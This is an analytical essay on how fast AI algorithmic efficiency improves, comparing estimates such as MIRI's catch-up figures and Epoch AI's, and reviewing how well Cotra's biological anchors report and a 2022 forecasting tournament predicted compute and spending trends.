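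The data from Mertens and colleagues include both kinds of progress. Improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Over a slightly longer period, the least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or around 60-fold a year. This last figure is the least reliable of the three because it depends on a few models that used very little compute.

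Policy writers don't always separate gains in pretraining efficiency from catch-up. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower end comes from fitting pretraining performance up to 2023, and the upper end from a study of catch-up since then. The paper addresses the risk that dangerous models become trainable on small, unmonitored computers, so catch-up is the right measure, and the threefold figure probably understates that risk.

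### The case for 60-fold catch-up

The upper end of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages about ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), it lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold reduction in compute per year, which the title rounds up, and the median gives a 16-fold reduction. The compute needed halves about every two months at the first rate and every three months at the second.

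The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the compute to train, equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold a year. However, it reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run than the older one, so part of the compute saved in training is now spent on inference.

Critics objected that the result depends on a few wastefully trained models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have reached their scores by using a huge amount of compute rather than using it well, so the next model to match them was bound to look efficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3, reached the same index level and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. That difference is too large to come from a week of progress in algorithms.

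The objection is only partly right. Removing those two models, out of about 80, lowers the weighted average considerably, from 57-fold to 44-fold. The median is the safer number because it stays at 16-fold.

The individual slopes are a bigger worry, since they run from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so one compute estimate that is far too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold until its author corrected some wrong database entries. Newer models have also had more practice on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. MIRI's post allows for much of this and estimates overall catch-up at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho's best guess for software progress, including the later stages of training, is 10-fold, with an interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

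DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached an index score of about 66 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The post also predicted that a year later some developer would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. One of the critics predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction, so the two sides disagreed much less about what would happen than about what to call it. The date has now passed, but checking the predictions requires a trustworthy compute figure for whichever small model holds the record.

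| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–19 | Retraining to AlexNet's score | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Image recognition | Scaling-law fit | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models, 2012–23 | Scaling-law fit, pretraining only | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models at the frontier | Common capability scale | 6 (1 to 50) |
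| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Language models, 2022–25 | Least compute for a fixed score, major developers | About 6 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Language models, 2023–25 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) |

### Gains that grow with scale

A better algorithm often saves some developers a larger percentage of computation than others, but a single yearly rate assumes the same percentage for everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, the design that lets DeepSeek's V3 use only a small part of its parameters on each token. In the example, the design makes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP 4 times more efficient. A university laboratory training at the smaller scale would gain little, while a leading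 company training at the larger scale would get four times as much out of its chips.

Suppose that nobody invents anything else while training runs grow from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about seven years at fivefold annual growth. The new design's advantage over the old one rises from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 4, or about 20% a year. A researcher who compares each new model with the old design would report steady algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though nobody had invented anything new.

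A company can also calculate two different efficiency gains from the same algorithmic progress. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company ran its 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, which is a 2.5-fold gain. The higher figure suits a forecast in which compute keeps growing, and the lower one suits a forecast in which chips run short. Davidson thinks the gap is small in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before their compute has grown much.

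In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Epoch AI had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, swapped individual innovations in and out, and measured how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7-fold, but the innovations together saved only 7.9-fold because they overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

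They then trained transformers, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the scale of a notable model in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between model size and training data, adds 3.7-fold, and everything else adds 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap to Epoch AI's figure. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

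This requires a very large extrapolation, since the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the conclusion is about runs roughly 100,000 times larger. The curves may bend somewhere in between. The general pattern is still convincing, partly because it explains how efficiency could seem to rise so much when model designs have changed so little.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers with mixture of experts, trained on ever more compute, gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their yearly gain is zero. Someone who trains at only 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained about 20-fold from a decade of algorithmic progress, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. A yearly rate is therefore hard to interpret without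 its scale and baseline.

### Data, reinforcement learning and distillation

At a tenfold yearly rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain so much, and thinks much of the improvement came from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter and rewrite their data to suit the tasks they care about. Two companies that prepare such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat the much newer Qwen3 at predicting obscure internet spam from 2008, a skill no benchmark tests.

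Studies that use benchmark scores count this as algorithmic efficiency, although the algorithm may not have changed. Hernandez and Brown's measurement doesn't include it, because they trained every model on the same photographs. This may partly explain why their rate is so much lower than the recent ones.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent open project called nanochat matches its scores on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum essay, breaks this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. The breakdown is only a guess, but data is the largest item in it. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slow for catch-up,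 and roughly what scale dependence would predict for such a small model.

The same essay suggests that developers count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, but only 40% once the company connects many more of them. Engineers then restore the speed to 60%. The company may call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who estimates its compute from the number of chips and a 60% utilisation has already counted it. Multiplying that estimate by 1.5 would overstate effective compute.

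Reinforcement learning creates a different problem because its gains can't show up in pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed this, and figures from Anthropic's December 2026 article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, show the same for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

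Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have. Its *AI software progress* compares the improvement to the arrival of the transformer. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, finds that frontier capability began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

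Benchmark-based studies pick up this gain, but they may attribute it to the wrong cause. Developers rarely publish the compute they use for reinforcement learning, so most estimates of training compute cover only pretraining. If a company uses ten times more compute for reinforcement learning and gets a better model, its recorded compute stays the same and the improvement looks like a gain in efficiency. Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, which measures of training compute exclude. Some of the apparent fall in cost therefore comes from leaving out this spending.

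Distillation raises the same accounting question more sharply. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. Ho and colleagues exclude the distilled models they can identify, which makes sense for a study of the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. MIRI includes them, a reasonable choice for measuring catch-up because real followers do copy stronger models. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so neither approach gives a clean sample.

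Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. The forum essay proposes it as the main reason for the threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues measured in *The Price of Progress*. That figure happens to be close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and people have cited the two as if they confirmed each other, although one is for inference and the other for training.

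## Forecasting by extrapolating computing power

A forecaster who knows how fast effective compute is growing can estimate when it will reach the amount that a future capability seems to require. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median date was about 2052. By early 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the largest reason for the difference was the figure used for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency.

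### The biological anchors method

The calculation compares what a developer can afford with what the model needs:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when this product reaches the requirement, which Cotra defined as the FLOP that training would take with 2020 algorithms. The three terms on the right can be extrapolated from past trends, but the requirement cannot, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Cotra estimated it from biology instead. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing the brain might indicate how much a machine would need.

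Cotra made six estimates of how much computation that was and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) lists their medians and weights as follows.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
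| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher still | | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one running a company might wait years for it. The longer the horizon, the more computation training takes. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast, and the computing requirement varies with it by a factor of 100,000 across the three neural network anchors.

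Cotra then combined the anchors into one probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution at or below the computing power a developer can afford that year. This gave about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, illustrates the calculation. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending would double every two years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half, so physical compute would grow about 1.87-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32). For this anchor, Cotra also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two years, reaching a maximum 1,000-fold improvement by 2040. That cuts the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Physical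 compute would take 18 years to grow the necessary 75,000-fold from its 2025 level, so the date is about 2043. The run would cost around $500 billion, slightly above Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. The overall median is nearly a decade later because Cotra also gave weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors and to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

In 2023 Tom Davidson built on this structure in a model of how quickly AI might take over economic tasks. Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop in which AI systems that do part of the research speed up the growth in chips and algorithms. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. With its default settings, the interactive version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2040 for full automation of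 the economy.

### The inputs against what happened

Cotra's 2025 forecasts for spending and hardware were very good. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, about half of Cotra's $1 billion, and the cost trend that starts from GPT-4 reaches $1 billion in the autumn of 2025. Denain and Wu's middle assumptions about chip speed and rent imply 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, against Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷. Inflation widens that gap a little, because Cotra used 2020 dollars. This accuracy is impressive given that the largest runs of 2020 cost a few million dollars.

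The growth rates are more mixed. In the table, Cotra's first column starts from the report's guess that the largest unpublished run of 2020 had cost $2–8 million, which is among the passages Hadshar collected. The measured range combines figures from Alexander's retrospective and Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020–25 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, default settings | Measured |
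|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6 to 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | About 1.4 |
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4.6 | 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 | About 1.3 | 1.2 | About 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 11 to 15 |

Two figures circulate for the annual growth in effective compute that the models predicted, 3.6-fold and 2.5-fold. Davidson's default settings produce 2.5, and Cotra's settings for the years after 2025 produce nearly the same. Alexander's article gives 3.6 as the total for both models, but neither set of inputs produces it. The same article also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute, which it multiplies by 3 for algorithms to get the measured total of 10.7, so Alexander may have used the wrong number. The safe comparison is 2.5 predicted against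 at least 10.7 measured for Davidson, and roughly 5 against 10.7 for Cotra's first five years.

Algorithms therefore explain almost all of the shortfall in the first five years of Cotra's forecast. They explain a bit more than half of Davidson's, and the rest comes from growth in physical compute, which the model put at about 2 instead of 3.6 or more. Alexander judged that both were close on spending and hardware, which is fair to Cotra up to 2025 but generous to Davidson.

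A gap between 1.3 and 3 may look small next to requirements that span 13 orders of magnitude. Compounding makes it large:

1.3⁵ = 3.7 and 3⁵ = 243

The slower rate understates effective compute by a factor of 65 after five years and by more than 4,000 after ten. At 2.5-fold a year, effective compute takes about four and a half years to grow by a factor of 65, so this one input put the forecast that far behind in its first five years.

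Cotra's numbers imply 1.5 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP for the largest run of 2025. At the rate above, a $490 million run buys about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 243-fold algorithmic gain raises that to 5 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP, about 35 times Cotra's figure. That total already exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, so anyone who believed in that anchor should have expected transformative AI to be affordable by 2025. It is still nearly six orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon requirement.

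### Where the 1.3 came from

Cotra acknowledged having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, with its gain of 1.68-fold a year. A second source, Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in six other areas, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra relied on AI researcher Paul Christiano's summary of the survey.

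Cotra then assumed a slower rate for a transformative model. Both sources covered narrow problems with clear scores, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed, and such a model might need separate progress on vision, language and movement. Cotra therefore used a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, which is a 1.2 to 1.4-fold improvement a year. The reasoning was sensible, but progress on frontier models turned out to be faster than in the two sources.

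Without this adjustment, Cotra would have used a yearly factor of 1.68, which compounds to 13 over five years. That is better than 3.7 but still far short of 243. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about 30% of the shortfall, and reliance on the AlexNet result accounts for the rest. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and gains at the frontier have been much faster.

Hernandez and Brown's paper also reported a gain of almost fourfold a year in machine translation, which was a better guide because translation is the task closest to today's language models. Cotra's choice of the longer series was understandable, since it would have been hard to justify basing a forecast to 2100 on three years of data from one task. But the paper's two annual rates differed by more than a factor of two, which was a good reason to treat the rate as very uncertain.

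### Single numbers and ceilings

Cotra gave the computing requirement a very wide range of uncertainty, but for each anchor used a single value for each trend in prices, spending and algorithms. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, objected that the final distribution therefore left out all uncertainty about these trends and was too narrow. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, made the same criticism.

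The medium-horizon example shows how much this matters. With Cotra's values for money and hardware and no limit on algorithmic gains, the date depends on the algorithmic rate like this:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Year the requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2044 |
| 1.68 | 2039 |
| 3 | 2032 |

A forecaster who gave each of the three growth rates a one-in-three chance would have put a third of the probability on 2032 for an anchor that Cotra's single numbers placed in the 2040s. Uncertainty about a growth rate widens the distribution in both directions, but the early tail matters for anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

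Barnett and Hobbhahn agreed on the flaw but disagreed about which way to move the forecast. Barnett thought the price of compute would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, which would make the forecast later. It had halved only every three to four years in the previous decade, and Barnett gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. So far hardware has kept up with Cotra's forecast and perhaps beaten it. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did and was right, but had two more years of data. By December 2023 Hobbhahn's median was 2030 or earlier.

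Cotra's limits on total algorithmic gains, which ran from 100-fold for the lowest anchors to 100,000-fold for the highest, have attracted less attention than the rate of improvement but matter just as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, they reach the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit in the spring of 2026. After that, only money and hardware can close the gap, and the forecast date stays at 2043, the same as with the slower rate. The date moves to 2032 only if the forecaster also removes the limit.

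This qualifies Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. The claim is true if "algorithmic progress" includes the ceiling. Someone who changed only the yearly rate in Cotra's spreadsheet would have seen the forecast move less than the compounding suggests, and might have concluded that the rate didn't matter much.

### A forecast with almost no algorithmic progress

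In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and three colleagues used results from about a thousand research papers to measure how much extra compute had accompanied each drop in error rates. They then extended the curves with little allowance for better methods. At the time, the best systems mislabelled about 11.5% of the photographs in ImageNet, the test that Hernandez and Brown also used. They projected that reaching 5% would cost around $100 billion on the more favourable of two curves, and that reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars, about a million times the world's yearly output.

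The $100 billion figure was a reasonable estimate of the cost with 2020 methods, but it quickly became outdated as a guide to what anyone would pay. Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain in image recognition, or 98-fold over five years, and FLOP per dollar grew about fivefold. Together these gains would reduce the cost to roughly $190 million by 2025, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

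The prediction about ImageNet itself is hard to check. The best systems still mislabel 8 or 9% of the photographs, but by one estimate about 6% of the test labels are themselves wrong, so a 5% error rate may no longer mean much. Nobody spent $100 billion on ImageNet, and researchers moved on to harder tests.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress would become unaffordable unless researchers found much more efficient methods, and researchers did find them. Readers who remembered only the dollar figures would have been badly misled, because they would not have known to watch for improvements in efficiency.

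### Did the method fail, or only an input?

Alexander defends the method in the retrospective. He argues that progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres, that effective compute has been a workable measure, and that if the report had got one growth rate right, it would have given roughly the dates forecast today, which would have surprised everyone in 2020. As evidence, Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got human-level AI in about 2030.

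Crox, however, changed both the growth rates and the computing requirement. Using measured growth rates moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, moved it to late 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030. Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated from there to 100%. The measured growth rates therefore account for about half of the shift. The rest depends on the requirement, which no one can measure in advance.

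Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had attacked that part in a 2021 essay whose title calls biological forecasting "the trick that never works". He argued that the brain and evolution are no useful guide to how much computation a quite different process needs. He also argued that some new idea would probably make the calculation irrelevant, and that no multiplier on compute could represent it. Finally, he argued that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, people working hard on the problem would find other methods sooner. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did and offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, although not entirely seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

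The second argument has not held up so far, at least on Alexander's reading, because the regular curves relating compute to capability have mostly continued. The third can still be right, because either current methods succeed early or something replaces them, and both lead to dates before 2050. Alexander grants this, and the third argument seems to have been a better guide to the date than Cotra's whole calculation. Cotra also allowed for new methods, but only as a reason to think that the model gave too low a probability for later decades. For the near term, Cotra expected unforeseen obstacles, such as regulation, to slow progress.

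Critics on the forum LessWrong replied to Alexander in February 2026 that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part and that Cotra had got it badly wrong. Their favourite example is the evolution anchor, which assumes about 10²¹ creatures with neurons alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, so worms account for nearly all of the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. These critics think that keeping such a number in the average shows that the estimates no longer addressed the question. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the result hardly changes if only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days is kept.

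That argument supports the median of Cotra's forecast but not its spread. Her 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 22% chance of none before 2100 depend on the outer anchors and their weights, so if those anchors mean little, the probabilities do too.

The critics' more useful point is that rough estimates work when no single factor is wildly wrong. If a quick calculation has five uncertain factors, each wrong by about twofold in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than fivefold. This is why people can estimate the number of car dealerships in a country from a few guesses. But an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Cotra's algorithmic rate was wrong by a factor of 2.3, about the size of error expected in an ordinary guess, but after five years the resulting level was wrong by a factor of 65, which was too much for the other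 inputs to cancel.

Astral Codex Ten also revisits Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for decades, almost any amount of computing power eventually becomes affordable. Moore's law turned out not to be the weak point, but Nostalgebraist also briefly added that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things. Alexander counts this among the rare good critiques and sees its wider point as being that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two inputs.

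One commenter under Alexander's article suggested that the error may have arisen because the answer was settled in advance by what seemed respectable in 2020, and that if Cotra had used a faster algorithmic rate, another input would have shifted to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to do this, since hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter answered that Cotra found plenty of room in the 2022 revision. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to 2040 mainly by lowering the bar for what counts as transformative, giving more weight to short-horizon training and taking account of surprisingly fast recent progress, rather than by simply raising the algorithmic rate.

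Outsiders can't settle this, and there is no need to suspect dishonesty, but the method's flexibility is a problem. One reader recalls going through the spreadsheet in 2020, setting each input to a personal best guess, and getting a median of about 2030. This is evidence that the spreadsheet's structure could produce a good forecast, but equally that it could produce almost any forecast. The method is therefore most useful for its intermediate numbers, such as the cost of the largest training run in 2025, which readers can check long before the final forecast date.

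Later models mostly kept the structure but changed how they estimate the compute required. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets the user set investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the compute required. It bases that requirement on the measured relation between a language model's errors and its training compute instead of on biology. Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's single numbers, co-wrote the framework behind the model.

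### Whether reasoning models broke the trend

Cotra's calculation leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which reasoning models have relied on since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, by outside estimates, whereas each earlier numbered GPT model used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

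The LessWrong critics regard this as the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed how capability grows with compute. Alexander sees a real bend in the trend for the length of tasks that AI can complete, but thinks it is too small to explain an error of two decades. He is probably right about its size. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some benchmarks, which is one of the roughly 12 orders of magnitude that the forecast had to cover. At the measured growth in effective compute, a one-off tenfold gain brings the date forward by about a year.

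A lasting change in the growth rate would matter much more. Frontier capability has grown faster since 2024, and Ho's guess of tenfold yearly software progress would give a 100,000-fold gain over five years, compared with 243-fold at a threefold yearly rate. If the tenfold rate continues, forecasters who have just raised Cotra's estimate from 1.3-fold a year to threefold are again underestimating software progress.

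Such changes can hardly refute the method, because forecasters calculate algorithmic efficiency as whatever improvement the growth in training compute doesn't explain. A completely new technique would show up as a jump in efficiency, and the formula would still hold. The formula is therefore good for describing past progress but much less useful for forecasting the next five years, because algorithmic efficiency includes every unexpected change and is also the term that compounds fastest.

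Reasoning models also weaken one of the anchors' main assumptions, that long tasks require long-horizon training. Cotra's horizon is how long the trainers wait for feedback, not how long a task the finished model can complete. Alexander uses the second measure to rule out the short-horizon anchor, arguing that AI systems have already moved past tasks that take people seconds and were approaching day-long tasks in early 2026. But these models learned mostly by predicting the next word, with fairly short practice tasks afterwards, and they can still do work that takes a person hours. If short-horizon training is enough for such work, the requirement may be nearer 10³² FLOP than 3 × 10³⁴. Starting from 5 × 10²⁸ in mid-2025 and growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute reaches the lower figure in late 2028 and the higher one in early 2031.

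Those dates also assume that spending keeps growing. Reaching the higher figure would take a single training run costing on the order of $100 billion, and no company has come close to spending that much on one. The dates also account only for the cost of training. A model that has to reason for hours on each task could be affordable to train years before running it costs less than paying the people who now do the work.

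## Forecasts by expert judgement

Cotra chose the growth rates in the biological anchors model largely alone. A forecasting tournament puts questions like these to many people and rewards accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran one in 2022 that covered several of Cotra's inputs. The tournament's best-qualified forecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but OpenAI had probably already spent more than that on training GPT-4.

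### How a tournament works

Organisers ask for numbers they can check later. For a yes-or-no question, each person gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the cost of a training run, each person gives several percentiles. A 95th percentile of $70 million means that the person sees a 5% chance that the true cost is higher.

When the answer is known, the organisers apply a scoring rule. The best-known rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

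penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave 2.3% to an event that happened scores 0.95, and someone who gave 8.6% scores 0.84. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. A common rule for percentiles also rewards honest forecasts. For a 95th percentile, it penalises each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the forecast 19 times as heavily as each dollar by which it falls short, so forecasters do best by naming a figure that they expect the outcome to exceed one time in twenty.

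"Superforecasters" are people who have scored very well under such rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines them as people who either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Both dealt mainly with geopolitics, so good scores there are evidence of careful reasoning about probabilities but not of knowledge about chips.

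Scoring rules also need outcomes, which questions about the distant future don't have yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore also rewarded people for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change or catastrophic risk in general.

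### The 2022 cost questions

Three of the questions match inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computing hardware, the largest sum spent on one AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an image classifier compared with AlexNet. Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The ranges in the table run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th percentile. The last column uses the cost and efficiency estimates from earlier sections.

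| Quantity | Cotra | Superforecasters' median (range) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by end of 2024 ($10–70 million) | $190–380 million at end of 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷, revised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸, depending on method |
| Years for spending to double | 2 to 2.5 | 8.4 (6.7 to 11.2) | 0.6 to 0.8 |
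| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 (2.6 to 7.5) | About 2 |
| Years for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 (1.5 to 3.4) | 0.75 for image recognition |

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each of these questions. Five or six of the experts specialised in AI. The experts' forecasts tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were.

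The superforecasters did worst on spending. GPT-4, which cost an estimated $40 million to train, exceeded their median forecast within five months of the tournament's end. If costs then grew 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, the largest training run at the end of 2024 cost five to eleven times their median forecast and well over their 95th percentile. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was off by only about a factor of two.

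Their longer forecast was even worse. A doubling time of 8.4 years raises $35 million to only about $300 million in 2050, and Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025. By the same calculation, their 95th percentile for 2050 is about $1 billion. Extrapolating from GPT-4, costs reach that level in late 2025 if they grow 3.5-fold a year, and in late 2026 if they grow 2.4-fold.

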